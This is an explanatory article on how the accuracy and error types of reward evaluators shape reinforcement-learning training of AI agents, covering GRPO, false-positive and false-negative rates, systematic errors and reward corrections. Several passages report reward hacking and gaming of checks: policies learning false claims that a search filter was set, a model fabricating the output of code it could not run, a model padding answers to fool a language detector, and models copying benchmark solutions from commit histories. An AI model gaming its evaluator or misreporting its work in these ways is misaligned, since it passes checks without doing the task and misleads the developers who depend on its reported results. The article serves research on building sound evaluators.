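# How the choice of reward evaluator affects the success of trained AI agents

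## How an evaluator supplies the reward when an agent is trained

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by acting in an environment, for example by clicking through a website, editing files or operating a phone. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour that led to high rewards more likely.

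The model being trained is the *policy*, which acts as a rule for choosing the next action. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and final answer. An *evaluator* is anything that turns a trajectory into a reward. In chess the evaluator is trivial, because the rules determine who won. Tasks like booking a table or fixing a bug have no such rules, so developers have to build an evaluator, and it is sometimes wrong about *true success*, meaning whether the agent actually did the task. The training algorithm's only information about true success is the evaluator's reward.

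### One web task, from instruction to weight update

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on live websites. One trajectory they published illustrates the loop clearly. The agent was told to find the closest 5-star dentist to zip code 98011.

At each turn, the policy receives the current screenshot, the text of its own earlier turns, and short messages from the browser about what the last action did. It replies with some reasoning and one or more actions from a list of 13, such as click, write, scroll and done. In this example, it typed "dentist" into the search box of a health directory, which returned dentists in Quincy, Washington. It then opened the rating filter, selected five stars and applied the filter. On the fourth turn, it ended the attempt and answered with a dentist in Quincy, 0.2 miles away, rated 5.0 based on one review. The search location never changed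 to zip code 98011, and the address in the answer had a different zip code.

The evaluator first uses code to check the form of the attempt. Repeated malformed commands earn −1, and an attempt that runs out of steps or gives no final answer earns 0. A completed attempt goes to a judge, a vision-language model that receives the instruction, the final answer, three recent screenshots, and the list of actions with the browser's messages. The judge must end its reply with SUCCESS, which earns 1, or NOT SUCCESS, which earns 0. It marked the dentist attempt NOT SUCCESS on the ground that the screenshots showed Quincy throughout.

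A single 0 carries little information, since the task might be easy or close to impossible. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Yang and colleagues adapted, deals with this by comparison. The policy attempts the same task several times, five in their case, and each trajectory's reward R becomes an advantage A:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the five attempts at the dentist task earned 1 and three earned 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If one attempt in five succeeded, it would get +2 and the failures −0.5 each, so a rare success on a hard task gets more weight than a routine one. If all five attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues discarded such groups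 and kept sampling until they had 48 usable ones for each round of training.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in those trajectories more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has risen to 1.28 times its old value or fallen to 0.8 times, which keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. All tokens in a trajectory share one advantage, so the algorithm pushes down the probability of every token in the Quincy attempt, including those for the sensible clicks on the rating filter. It relies on other attempts, in which the same clicks led to a right answer, to raise the probability of those clicks again.

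Agents often get only one score per trajectory because success depends on the whole attempt. A click on the rating filter doesn't show whether the answer will be right. An evaluator can also score each step, but this is much harder. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, has a judge review attempts of up to hundreds of steps and work out which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress.

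### What evaluators receive and what they cost

The main OpenWebRL run consumed about 54,000 trajectories. At that volume the price of a verdict matters a good deal.

*Rule-based checks* are written as code and take the least compute of any evaluator, almost none. For web tasks, the code compares the agent's answer with an expected string, looks for an expected element on the final page, or checks that the final address matches the expected one. For programming tasks, it is usually a suite of unit tests. These checks ignore most of the trajectory. Writing them takes more effort than running them, since each task needs its own, and they work best where the developer controls the environment. In Yang and colleagues' overview of earlier projects, those that trained on simulated or self-hosted websites mostly used rules, and those that trained on the open web prompted a model to judge.

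A *general-purpose judge* is a language model that has not been trained for the task at hand. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, explains that such a judge may capture some of the meaning that human evaluators understand and automatic metrics miss, while scaling better than human evaluation. Its prompt may include only the last screenshot, the full sequence of screenshots, or a text summary of the page. A typical OpenWebRL run made 43,200 calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for about $545, or a little over a cent per verdict.

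Yang and colleagues also built a *domain-adapted evaluator*, a model further trained on labelled trajectories from the kind of task it will score. Theirs has 8 billion parameters and learned from 12,500 trajectories labelled by GPT-4.1, so it presumably picked up some of GPT-4.1's mistakes. It takes the same inputs as the judge it replaces and removes the fees for outside calls, but its users must pay to collect labels and run their own hardware.

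Human evaluators see the most information about each attempt, but they are also the most expensive. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 trajectories from a phone agent, with two to four students labeling each one. The students were given a video of each attempt, along with every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning. It is hard to imagine doing this for 54,000 trajectories during a training run, so human labels mostly serve to train or test the other evaluators.

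### False positives and false negatives

An evaluator that gives a yes-or-no verdict can accept a trajectory that failed or reject one that succeeded. The counts below are invented for an example with 100 trajectories, 40 of which actually succeeded.

| | Evaluator rewards | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Task not done | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

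The 15 rewarded failures are false positives, and the false positive rate, ρ+, is their share of all failures, 15/60 or 25%. The 8 rejected successes are false negatives, and the false negative rate, ρ−, is their share of all successes, 8/40 or 20%. *Precision* is the share of rewarded trajectories that succeeded, 32/47 or 68%. *Recall* is the share of successes that the evaluator rewards, 32/40 or 80%, which equals 1 − ρ−.

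Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds as well as on the evaluator's error rates, so it is not interchangeable with the false positive rate. If only 20 of the 100 attempts succeed and the evaluator has the same error rates, rewarding 80% of successes and 25% of failures, it rewards 16 successes and 20 failures. Its precision drops to 44%. Precision measured on a competent agent's trajectories can therefore overstate how precise the evaluator will be in training, when it will mostly score a weaker agent's trajectories.

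An evaluator's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates can differ widely. *TeamBench* (2026) compared language-model verifiers with a deterministic grader over 1,083 runs and found that the verifiers accepted 49.4% of the failed work but rejected only 6.6% of the valid work.

### How often evaluators of web and phone agents err

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, across five web benchmarks, and had experts decide whether each trajectory succeeded. They then compared the benchmarks' official rule-based checks and 12 judges with the experts. The table shows a selection of the results. Its last two rows show later results that Yang and colleagues report for trained judges.

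| Evaluator | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official rule-based checks | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o, with text structure of the final page | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with final screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with text structure of the final page | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| NNetNav judge (Llama 3.3) | 52.5 | 82.4 |
| WebJudge-7B (trained) | 75.7 | 58.0 |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B (trained) | 72.8 | 72.5 |

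None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the trajectories each one accepted were failures. The most precise judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, but GPT-4o on WebArena, which covers shopping, forums, maps and similar sites.

The rules made the opposite error, missing 44% of the successes. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the check rejected this because it accepted only the park's name. Such errors lowered the measured success rate. On WebArena, the rules put the Claude agent's success rate at 30.8%, compared with 55.1% from the experts and 64.1% from the GPT-4o judge. The rules also ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher. But rules can do very well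 in the right setting, such as WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, where they had 100% precision and 91.9% recall.

The judges often gave false positives because they missed a detail of the instruction. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon-like character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described a purchase in its verdict. In other cases, the judge accepted a false statement from the agent's reasoning, such as that a search filter was on.

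Newer measurements give different figures. The trained judges in the table gained a few points of precision but lost recall. Yang and colleagues say their 8-billion-parameter judge has the best recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall) in their comparison, but the GPT-4o judge scores higher on both. They also consider their result a lower bound, because the benchmark's trajectories lack the browser messages that their judge normally receives.

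On phone tasks, Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods on five underlying models and found accuracies (the share of all verdicts that were right) between 76% and 91%, again with no method best throughout. Two judges with the same prompt can still push a policy in different directions, because their errors can depend on the underlying model. Among trajectories that at least four of five methods misjudged, 30 of 48 were false negatives with GPT-5-mini, while 71 of 78 were false positives with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

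Much lower error rates may be possible. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false positive rates of at least 45% for one widely used web judge and at least 22% for another, against almost zero for the verifier it introduces. The near-zero figure comes from the verifier's own builders, so it deserves some caution. An evaluator's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a GPT-4.1-mini judge with the correct answers in its prompt agreed with people on 48 of 50 cases. But most of those cases were clear failures, and developers seldom have the correct answers for tasks on the open web.

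Human labels are an imperfect standard. In Wang and colleagues' data, pairs of annotators agreed on whether an agent had succeeded 88.4% of the time. A second annotator labeled part of AgentRewardBench and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time. In both projects, the annotators discussed their disagreements until they settled on a single label.

### Unit tests err too

Coding tasks can also be unreliable, even though a program either passes its tests or fails them. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that takes its tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents with access to the code then investigated those tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent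 investigation found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) and the engineers' review found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

Some tests rejected working solutions because they enforced details that the instructions never mentioned. Others covered too little of the requested feature and accepted incomplete fixes; the engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The 30% is the share of tasks with flawed tests, not the share of attempts graded wrongly, since a flawed test can still grade many attempts correctly. The true share could be higher, because the closer review covered only the flagged tasks.

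An independent audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Some tests required an exact class name. That count leaves out lenient tests, so it does not obviously conflict with OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions, which pass every test, from the projects' commit histories.

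OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older test, but OpenAI retracted that advice in the July audit.

### Training, selecting and measuring

SWE-bench Pro is used mainly to measure finished models, where an evaluator's mistakes do less damage than in training because they don't change the agents. A judge that overscores every agent by the same amount still ranks them correctly, and a sample of human labels can show how far off the totals are.

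Developers also use evaluators to pick among finished attempts. Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 68.4% of tasks on average with one try per task, and on over 90% when any success in four tries counted. A perfect evaluator could achieve most of that improvement by picking out the successful try. If a poor evaluator picks a failed attempt instead, the mistake affects only that task.

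In training, the evaluator's verdicts change the policy, and the changed policy produces the next trajectories the evaluator scores. If the judge had accepted the Quincy dentist, the error would have changed a leaderboard score by one task. In training, the same error would have made the policy slightly more likely to leave the search location unchanged next time.

Researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed collection of trajectories, often from other agents, while the policy being trained keeps changing its behavior. A more accurate evaluator therefore may not train a better agent.

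## How evaluator mistakes change the policy update

Random mistakes are the easiest to analyse. Suppose an evaluator has a false positive rate of ρ+ and a false negative rate of ρ−, and the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the trajectory truly succeeded. Let r* be true success (1 or 0) and r be the reward the evaluator gives.

A failure then earns ρ+ on average and a success earns 1 − ρ−. The difference between them is the *Youden index*:

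J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

One line therefore gives the expected reward in both cases:

E[r | r*] = ρ+ + J r*

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this formula. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. If the policy succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the mean is ρ+ + J s. Subtracting it cancels the constant ρ+ and leaves an expected signal of J(r* − s), which is J times the signal from a perfect evaluator, r* − s.

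In practice, the mean comes from a small group of attempts that includes the one being compared with it. Cai and colleagues prove that this multiplies the expected update by a further 1 − 1/K, where K is the group size, but does not change its direction. For a group of five, the factor is 0.8.

J is 1 for a perfect evaluator. When J is between 0 and 1, successes still earn more than failures on average, so training favours them. At 0, they earn the same on average, and the policy has nothing to learn from. A coin flip and an evaluator that accepts everything (ρ+ = 1, ρ− = 0) both have a J of 0. Below 0, failures earn more than successes on average, and training makes the policy worse. A lenient evaluator can still have a J well above 0. The TeamBench verifiers, for example, accepted about half of the failed work and had a J of 0.44.

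### A worked example

An evaluator with ρ+ = 0.15 and ρ− = 0.10 has J = 0.75. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, then out of 100 trajectories the evaluator rewards, on average, 18 of the 20 successes and 12 of the 80 failures, so 60% of the rewarded trajectories are real successes. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the evaluator rewards 4.5 successes and 14.25 failures on average, so only 24% of the rewarded trajectories are real successes.

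GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. For a yes-or-no reward with mean q, σ is √(q(1 − q)). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected advantages of a success and a failure differ by J/σ. Errors lower J, and when successes are rare, false positives also raise σ, so both effects shrink this difference.

| | 20% true success | 5% true success |
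|---|---|---|
| Share of trajectories rewarded | 30% | 18.75% |
| Share of rewarded trajectories that succeeded | 60% | 24% |
| σ of the rewards | 0.458 | 0.390 |
| Advantage gap, this evaluator | 1.64 | 1.92 |
| Advantage gap, perfect evaluator | 2.50 | 4.59 |
| Gap as a share of its clean value | 65% | 42% |

These figures assume a group large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the policy's true ones. In groups of eight, the loss is milder, and the values in the last row become about 70% and 65%. At a 5% success rate, two thirds of such groups contain no successes, so even a perfect evaluator has no success to distinguish from the failures.

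Training can work even when three quarters of the rewarded trajectories are failures. At a 5% success rate, the evaluator rewards only 15% of failures, and GRPO makes the other 85% less likely. A rewarded trajectory gets an advantage of +2.08 and a rejected one gets −0.48, so the average failure gets 0.15 × 2.08 − 0.85 × 0.48, or about −0.10, while the average success gets +1.83. Because the errors are random, the rewarded failures have nothing in common that the policy could learn to repeat. They are spread over many kinds of failure, and over enough groups the updates against each kind outweigh the updates in its favour.

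Low precision still hurts training. In a group of eight failures, this evaluator gives at least one false reward 73% of the time. Yang and colleagues' filter would discard the whole group if the evaluator were perfect, but a false reward lets the group through. GRPO then raises the probability of the rewarded failure and lowers the probability of the others, even though all eight failed. These updates cancel out on average, but they use up training steps and make progress more erratic.

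### Rate or fate

Rad and colleagues turned the J/σ gap into an equation for how the success rate on a task changes during training. In the simplest version, with one kind of success and one kind of failure, it is:

ds/dt = η (J/σ) [s(1 − s)]²

The paper writes the equation for the failure rate instead of the success rate s, which only flips the sign. η is the learning rate. One factor of s(1 − s) appears because GRPO needs both successes and failures to compare. The other appears because a given change to the model's weights moves a probability less when that probability is already near 0 or 1.

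Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the success rate climbs towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards 0% if J is negative. If J is exactly 0, the success rate changes only through random drift. A policy that never succeeds at a task doesn't improve, however good the evaluator, because there are no successes to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes only the rate of learning, so a noisy evaluator should eventually produce the same policy as a perfect one.

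The paper suggests as a rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The rule leaves out the effect of σ, which can be large. In the worked example, J is 0.75, so the rule implies about a third more steps. But the paper's equation implies that learning at a 5% success rate is 2.4 times slower than with a perfect evaluator. Noise slows learning the most on hard tasks, where progress is already slow.

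To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They treated unit test verdicts as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. The model made eight attempts at each of 10,239 problems, over two passes through the data (1,410 training steps). They ran each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first try. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

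| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the near-total collapse at −0.1 is larger than expected for such a small negative J. One possible cause, according to Rad and colleagues, is that the model wrote longer answers as it got worse. The training software gave a reward of 0 to any answer over the length limit, so longer answers would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

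The evidence that noise leaves the eventual outcome of training unchanged is weaker. Every noisy run ended below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do. Whether noise only slows learning or also changes its eventual outcome may not matter much to a developer with a fixed budget, since slower learning alone means a worse agent when training stops.

Their theory also has an exception for training with a KL penalty, which many recipes add to pull the policy back towards the model it started from. With that penalty, the success rate settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting model. Noise then changes the final policy, and extra training can't make up the difference. Rad and colleagues switched the penalty off in their experiment.

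*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of evaluator errors and reports mixed results for random noise. In a test by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of maths problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. J averages only 0.2 in that setting, so the result is good evidence for the theory. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although under the theory a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed training length, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points.

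A model's score can rise even when J = 0. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B completely random rewards, its score on the same maths test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule amplifies behaviours the model already had, and another is that the test problems were in its training data. Either way, a gain in one model's score is weak evidence that the evaluator was informative.

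### Why systematic errors break the result

The result rests on two assumptions that Cai and colleagues state explicitly. The evaluator's error rates must be the same for every task and every response. Among trajectories with the same true outcome, its mistakes must also be independent of what the policy did.

The first assumption fails whenever some tasks have worse checks than others. An average J of 0.75 could come from tasks that all have a J of 0.75, or from a set where J is 1 on three quarters of the tasks and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the policy learns nothing directly from a quarter of its tasks. The SWE-bench Pro tests that required an exact class name are close to a J of 0, because a correct solution almost never passes them.

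Failures of the second assumption do more damage. A *systematic error* is a mistake tied to a recognisable feature of the trajectory, such as a phrase, a format or a claim in the final answer. Unlike random errors, systematic errors give the policy a feature it can learn to produce or avoid.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example has the same error rates as before, but all its false positives come from one source: it believes any agent that claims to have set a search filter. Out of 100 trajectories there are 20 successes, 12 failures with a false claim about the filter, and 68 other failures. The evaluator accepts all 12 false claims and rejects the other 68 failures, so ρ+ is 12/80, or 15%. J is still 0.75 and the mean reward is still 0.30. The expected advantages are now:

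| Kind of trajectory | Share of attempts | Expected reward | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.90 | +1.31 |
| Failure with a false claim | 12% | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| Other failure | 68% | 0 | −0.65 |

Failures still have a negative average advantage, as the theory requires, but GRPO reinforces the false claim more strongly than it reinforces success. As more failures include the claim, the false positive rate rises. If 95% of them did, ρ+ would be 0.95 and J would be −0.05, so the J that the developer measured before training would no longer describe the evaluator.

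Cai and colleagues give the general form. Let G be the change to the weights that would make a trajectory more probable. The reward's contribution to the update is then:

E[r G | r*] = E[r | r*] E[G | r*] + Cov(r, G | r*)

The first term is the random-error result. The second is the covariance between the reward and the direction of the update among trajectories with the same true outcome. This covariance is zero when errors are random. When errors are systematic, it pushes the policy towards features that lead to undeserved rewards and away from features that lead to undeserved rejections.

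Even a fairly mild dependence of error rates on the type of answer can do harm. Cai and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with a false positive rate of 0.2 for all answers. The false negative rate was 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for answers in riskier formats, such as decimals, so J was positive for both groups, at 0.75 and 0.35. Yet without the corrections that the team proposes for known error rates, the model's average over six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. This suggests that a positive J isn't enough, though the test used a single small model and doesn't isolate which part of the noise caused the drop.

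*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of random and systematic evaluator errors. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Code can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and still measure the true success rate. With a correct evaluator, both models' success rates rose from about 20% to 90%.

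Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed training, much as Rad and colleagues predict. In Gupta and Joshi's interpretation, the one exception was OLMo, which performed worse at the end of training when the evaluator rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives also delayed learning. In one run, the evaluator rejected every correct answer that contained a common formatting symbol, so the models stopped using the symbol and then learned the task. In a more extreme run, it rejected every correct answer written in English. The false negative rate started near 100%, which puts J near 0, so the theory for random errors would predict almost no learning. But Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that could fool the language detector. Both then improved at the sums.

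Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the evaluator accepted answers that were only close, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned a reward, which left little difference between attempts to learn from, and true success stalled. Training also stalled when the evaluator accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When it accepted any answer containing "python", true success fell almost to zero because the model learned to write code it couldn't run and then make up the result.

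Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting only those on one side of the true value. This evaluator made strictly fewer mistakes at the start than the symmetric one, but it trained worse models, especially with OLMo. Their sums are much simpler than an agent's tasks, and real evaluators have several faults at once. Still, the experiment shows that neither the initial error rate nor the initial J is enough to predict how training will go.

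### Which kind of error does more harm

In Rad and colleagues' two runs at J = 0.3, the model trained with an evaluator that made only false negatives solved 16.0% of problems, and the model trained with one that made only false positives solved 14.6%. The gap is about eight problems out of 594, so it is weak evidence that the two error types differ in effect.

Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. To explain this, they cite a result that, late in training, the remaining failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are some. By that reasoning, the evaluator with only false positives should have done better, but it did worse.

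Their J/σ formula offers a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, an evaluator that makes only false negatives gives very few rewards, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies each one. The advantage gap is about 52% of its clean value, compared with 23% for an evaluator that makes only false positives. In groups of eight, the figures are closer, about 33% and 27%. The formula also predicts that the ranking reverses once the policy succeeds more than half the time. A model whose success rate never got far past 20% wouldn't have reached that point on most problems.

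The same formula helps with a disagreement about what developers should prioritize in an evaluator. Gupta and Joshi note that Plesner and colleagues advise putting precision first, while Rad and colleagues advise raising J. A strict evaluator with ρ+ = 0.02 and ρ− = 0.33 has a J of 0.65, and a lenient one with ρ+ = 0.25 and ρ− = 0.05 has a J of 0.70. When the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the strict evaluator gives the larger advantage gap, 2.33 against 1.50. When it succeeds 50% of the time, the lenient one gives a slightly larger gap, 1.43 against 1.37. So if errors are random, precision matters more early in training or on hard tasks, and J matters more as the policy improves.

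The case against false positives is stronger when errors are systematic. A policy can get around a systematic false negative by finding another correct answer that the evaluator accepts, in which case it still does the task. A systematic false positive lets it earn rewards without doing the task. False negatives can still do harm, because sometimes the evaluator accepts no alternative. Egashira and colleagues point out that a policy can't learn a domain from an evaluator that rejects everything in it.

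The effects of naturally occurring evaluator errors vary between studies. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left performance on held-out problems essentially unchanged. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit them. In a study by Xu and colleagues, a rule-based maths checker that rejected correct answers slowed learning and led to a final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected those rejections. The false negatives did more harm in these two studies, but the tasks were different, and a false positive that the policy can't learn to trigger is close to random noise.

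Cai and colleagues found the opposite when they trained four models on maths with either a rule-based checker or a language-model judge. The checker produced the better model every time, by 1.2 to 11.5 points on average. Training with the judge lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 12.6% to 8.7%. Maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers and judges by accepting wrong ones, so the result could mean that false positives do more harm, or that the judge was less accurate overall. In figures that Gupta and Joshi take from the same study, the checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on one maths benchmark, while a language-model verifier had rates of 16.2% for false negatives and 33.6% for false positives. J was therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the verifier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of error from the effect of the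 amount.

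## Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows how often an evaluator errs can try to correct for the errors mathematically. Researchers have proposed two such corrections, one that changes the reward and one that changes the policy update.

### The backward correction

The *backward correction* replaces the observed reward r with:

r̂ = (r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

The expected value of r is ρ+ + J r*, so subtracting ρ+ and dividing by J leaves r*. If the error rates are right, the corrected reward is therefore unbiased, meaning it equals true success on average.

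The evaluator from the earlier example has ρ+ = 0.15, ρ− = 0.10 and J = 0.75. The correction changes a reward of 1 to 0.85/0.75, or about 1.13, and a reward of 0 to −0.15/0.75, or −0.20. A successful trajectory receives 1.13 in 90% of cases and −0.20 otherwise, which averages 1. A failed trajectory receives 1.13 in 15% of cases and −0.20 otherwise, which averages 0.

The correction doesn't identify individual mistakes, so a failed attempt that the evaluator accepts now earns 1.13 instead of 1. The gap between the two possible rewards is 1/J, so a poor evaluator produces extreme rewards. With ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0.5, the rewards are 6 and −4. They still average 1 for successes and 0 for failures, but only over many attempts.

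### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false negative rate, ρ−. It multiplies G, the weight change that would make a trajectory more probable, by ρ− if the evaluator accepted the trajectory and by ρ− − 1 if the evaluator rejected it.

For the same evaluator, the multipliers are +0.10 and −0.90. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0 for successes and 0.15 × 0.10 − 0.85 × 0.90 = −0.75, or −J, for failures. On average, the update therefore directly lowers only the probability of failures, which makes successes more likely because the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1. The expected update is J times the one from a perfect evaluator. The multipliers never become extreme because nothing is divided by J.

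But both multipliers equal r − (1 − ρ−), which is the observed reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. So the forward correction pushes the policy, on average, in the same direction as the uncorrected reward. The value of ρ− can matter only through side effects, such as how much updates vary between batches and when the clipping rule applies.

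### Estimating the rates

One way to estimate the error rates is to run the evaluator on a labelled sample. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) set aside about 1,494 school maths problems, a fifth of a larger collection, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. They tested two reward models (models trained to score answers) on this sample. One accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the right ones. The other accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. These rates may not carry over to training, because an altered number may be easier to spot than a mistake the policy makes itself.

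Their bound on the sample size requires about 1,560 right and 1,560 wrong answers to estimate J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence if J is 0.75, and about 88,000 of each if J is 0.1. The bound is conservative, but the number of labels needed does grow with 1/J², so the worst evaluators require the most labels.

Cai and colleagues instead estimate ρ− using *appeals*. During training, a rule-based checker scores every answer, and a small language model, TinyV, rechecks a random 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 12 of those rejections, which suggests about 120 false negatives in all. The estimated ρ− is then 120/(400 + 120), or 23%. A moving average smooths this estimate as the policy changes.

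The method takes little compute, with 8,255 calls to TinyV in one full training run. It assumes that TinyV's verdicts are right and that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. The second assumption is reasonable for rule-based maths checkers, but it would fail for most of the web judges described earlier.

### GRPO cancels a constant correction

When the error rates are constant, the backward correction only shifts and rescales the reward. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. In a group of five attempts with two accepted, the corrected rewards are 1.13 for accepted attempts and −0.20 for rejected ones, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.65. The advantages are +1.22 and −0.82, the same as for the uncorrected rewards in the dentist example, so measuring the error rates and correcting for them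 does not change the trained agent.

Both research teams change GRPO to avoid this. For the backward correction, Cai and colleagues divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they also skip subtracting the group mean. As a side effect, when the evaluator rejects every attempt in a group, standard GRPO learns nothing, but the forward correction makes all of those attempts less likely.

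El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of true success, which they get by subtracting the variance that the evaluator's errors add. In the earlier example, this would restore the full advantage gap between successes and failures, making it 1.5 times as large at a 20% success rate and 2.4 times as large at 5%. The gap grows more for hard tasks than for easy ones, so the correction changes their relative weight in training. However, the variance estimate comes from only a handful of attempts and can be negative, so the method sets a floor.

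They also tested Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so dividing the reward by J still has an effect. If training includes a KL penalty, the correction restores the balance between the reward and the penalty. But a developer could get the same balance by multiplying the penalty by J, or by trying a few weaker penalties without measuring any error rates.

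Corrections help more when error rates differ between attempts at the same task. In the format test by Cai and colleagues described earlier, a correct answer received an average reward of 0.95 in a standard format and 0.55 in a riskier one. Correcting each format with its own error rates brings both averages to 1. An accepted answer then receives 1.07 in the standard format and 2.29 in the riskier one. GRPO can't cancel this correction because it shifts and rescales the rewards differently for each format. But the developer has to know beforehand which features of an answer affect the evaluator's error rates.

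Error rates that differ only between tasks are less useful, because all the attempts in a GRPO group share a task and the normalisation cancels those corrections too. Under Dr.GRPO, dividing by each task's own J would give badly checked tasks more influence, but it would also amplify the noise in their rewards.

### Results on mathematics

El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on the school maths problems with GRPO. The table shows its accuracy (%) afterwards.

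| Source of the reward | No correction | Backward correction only | With adjusted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with random flips (ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.1) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-based reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

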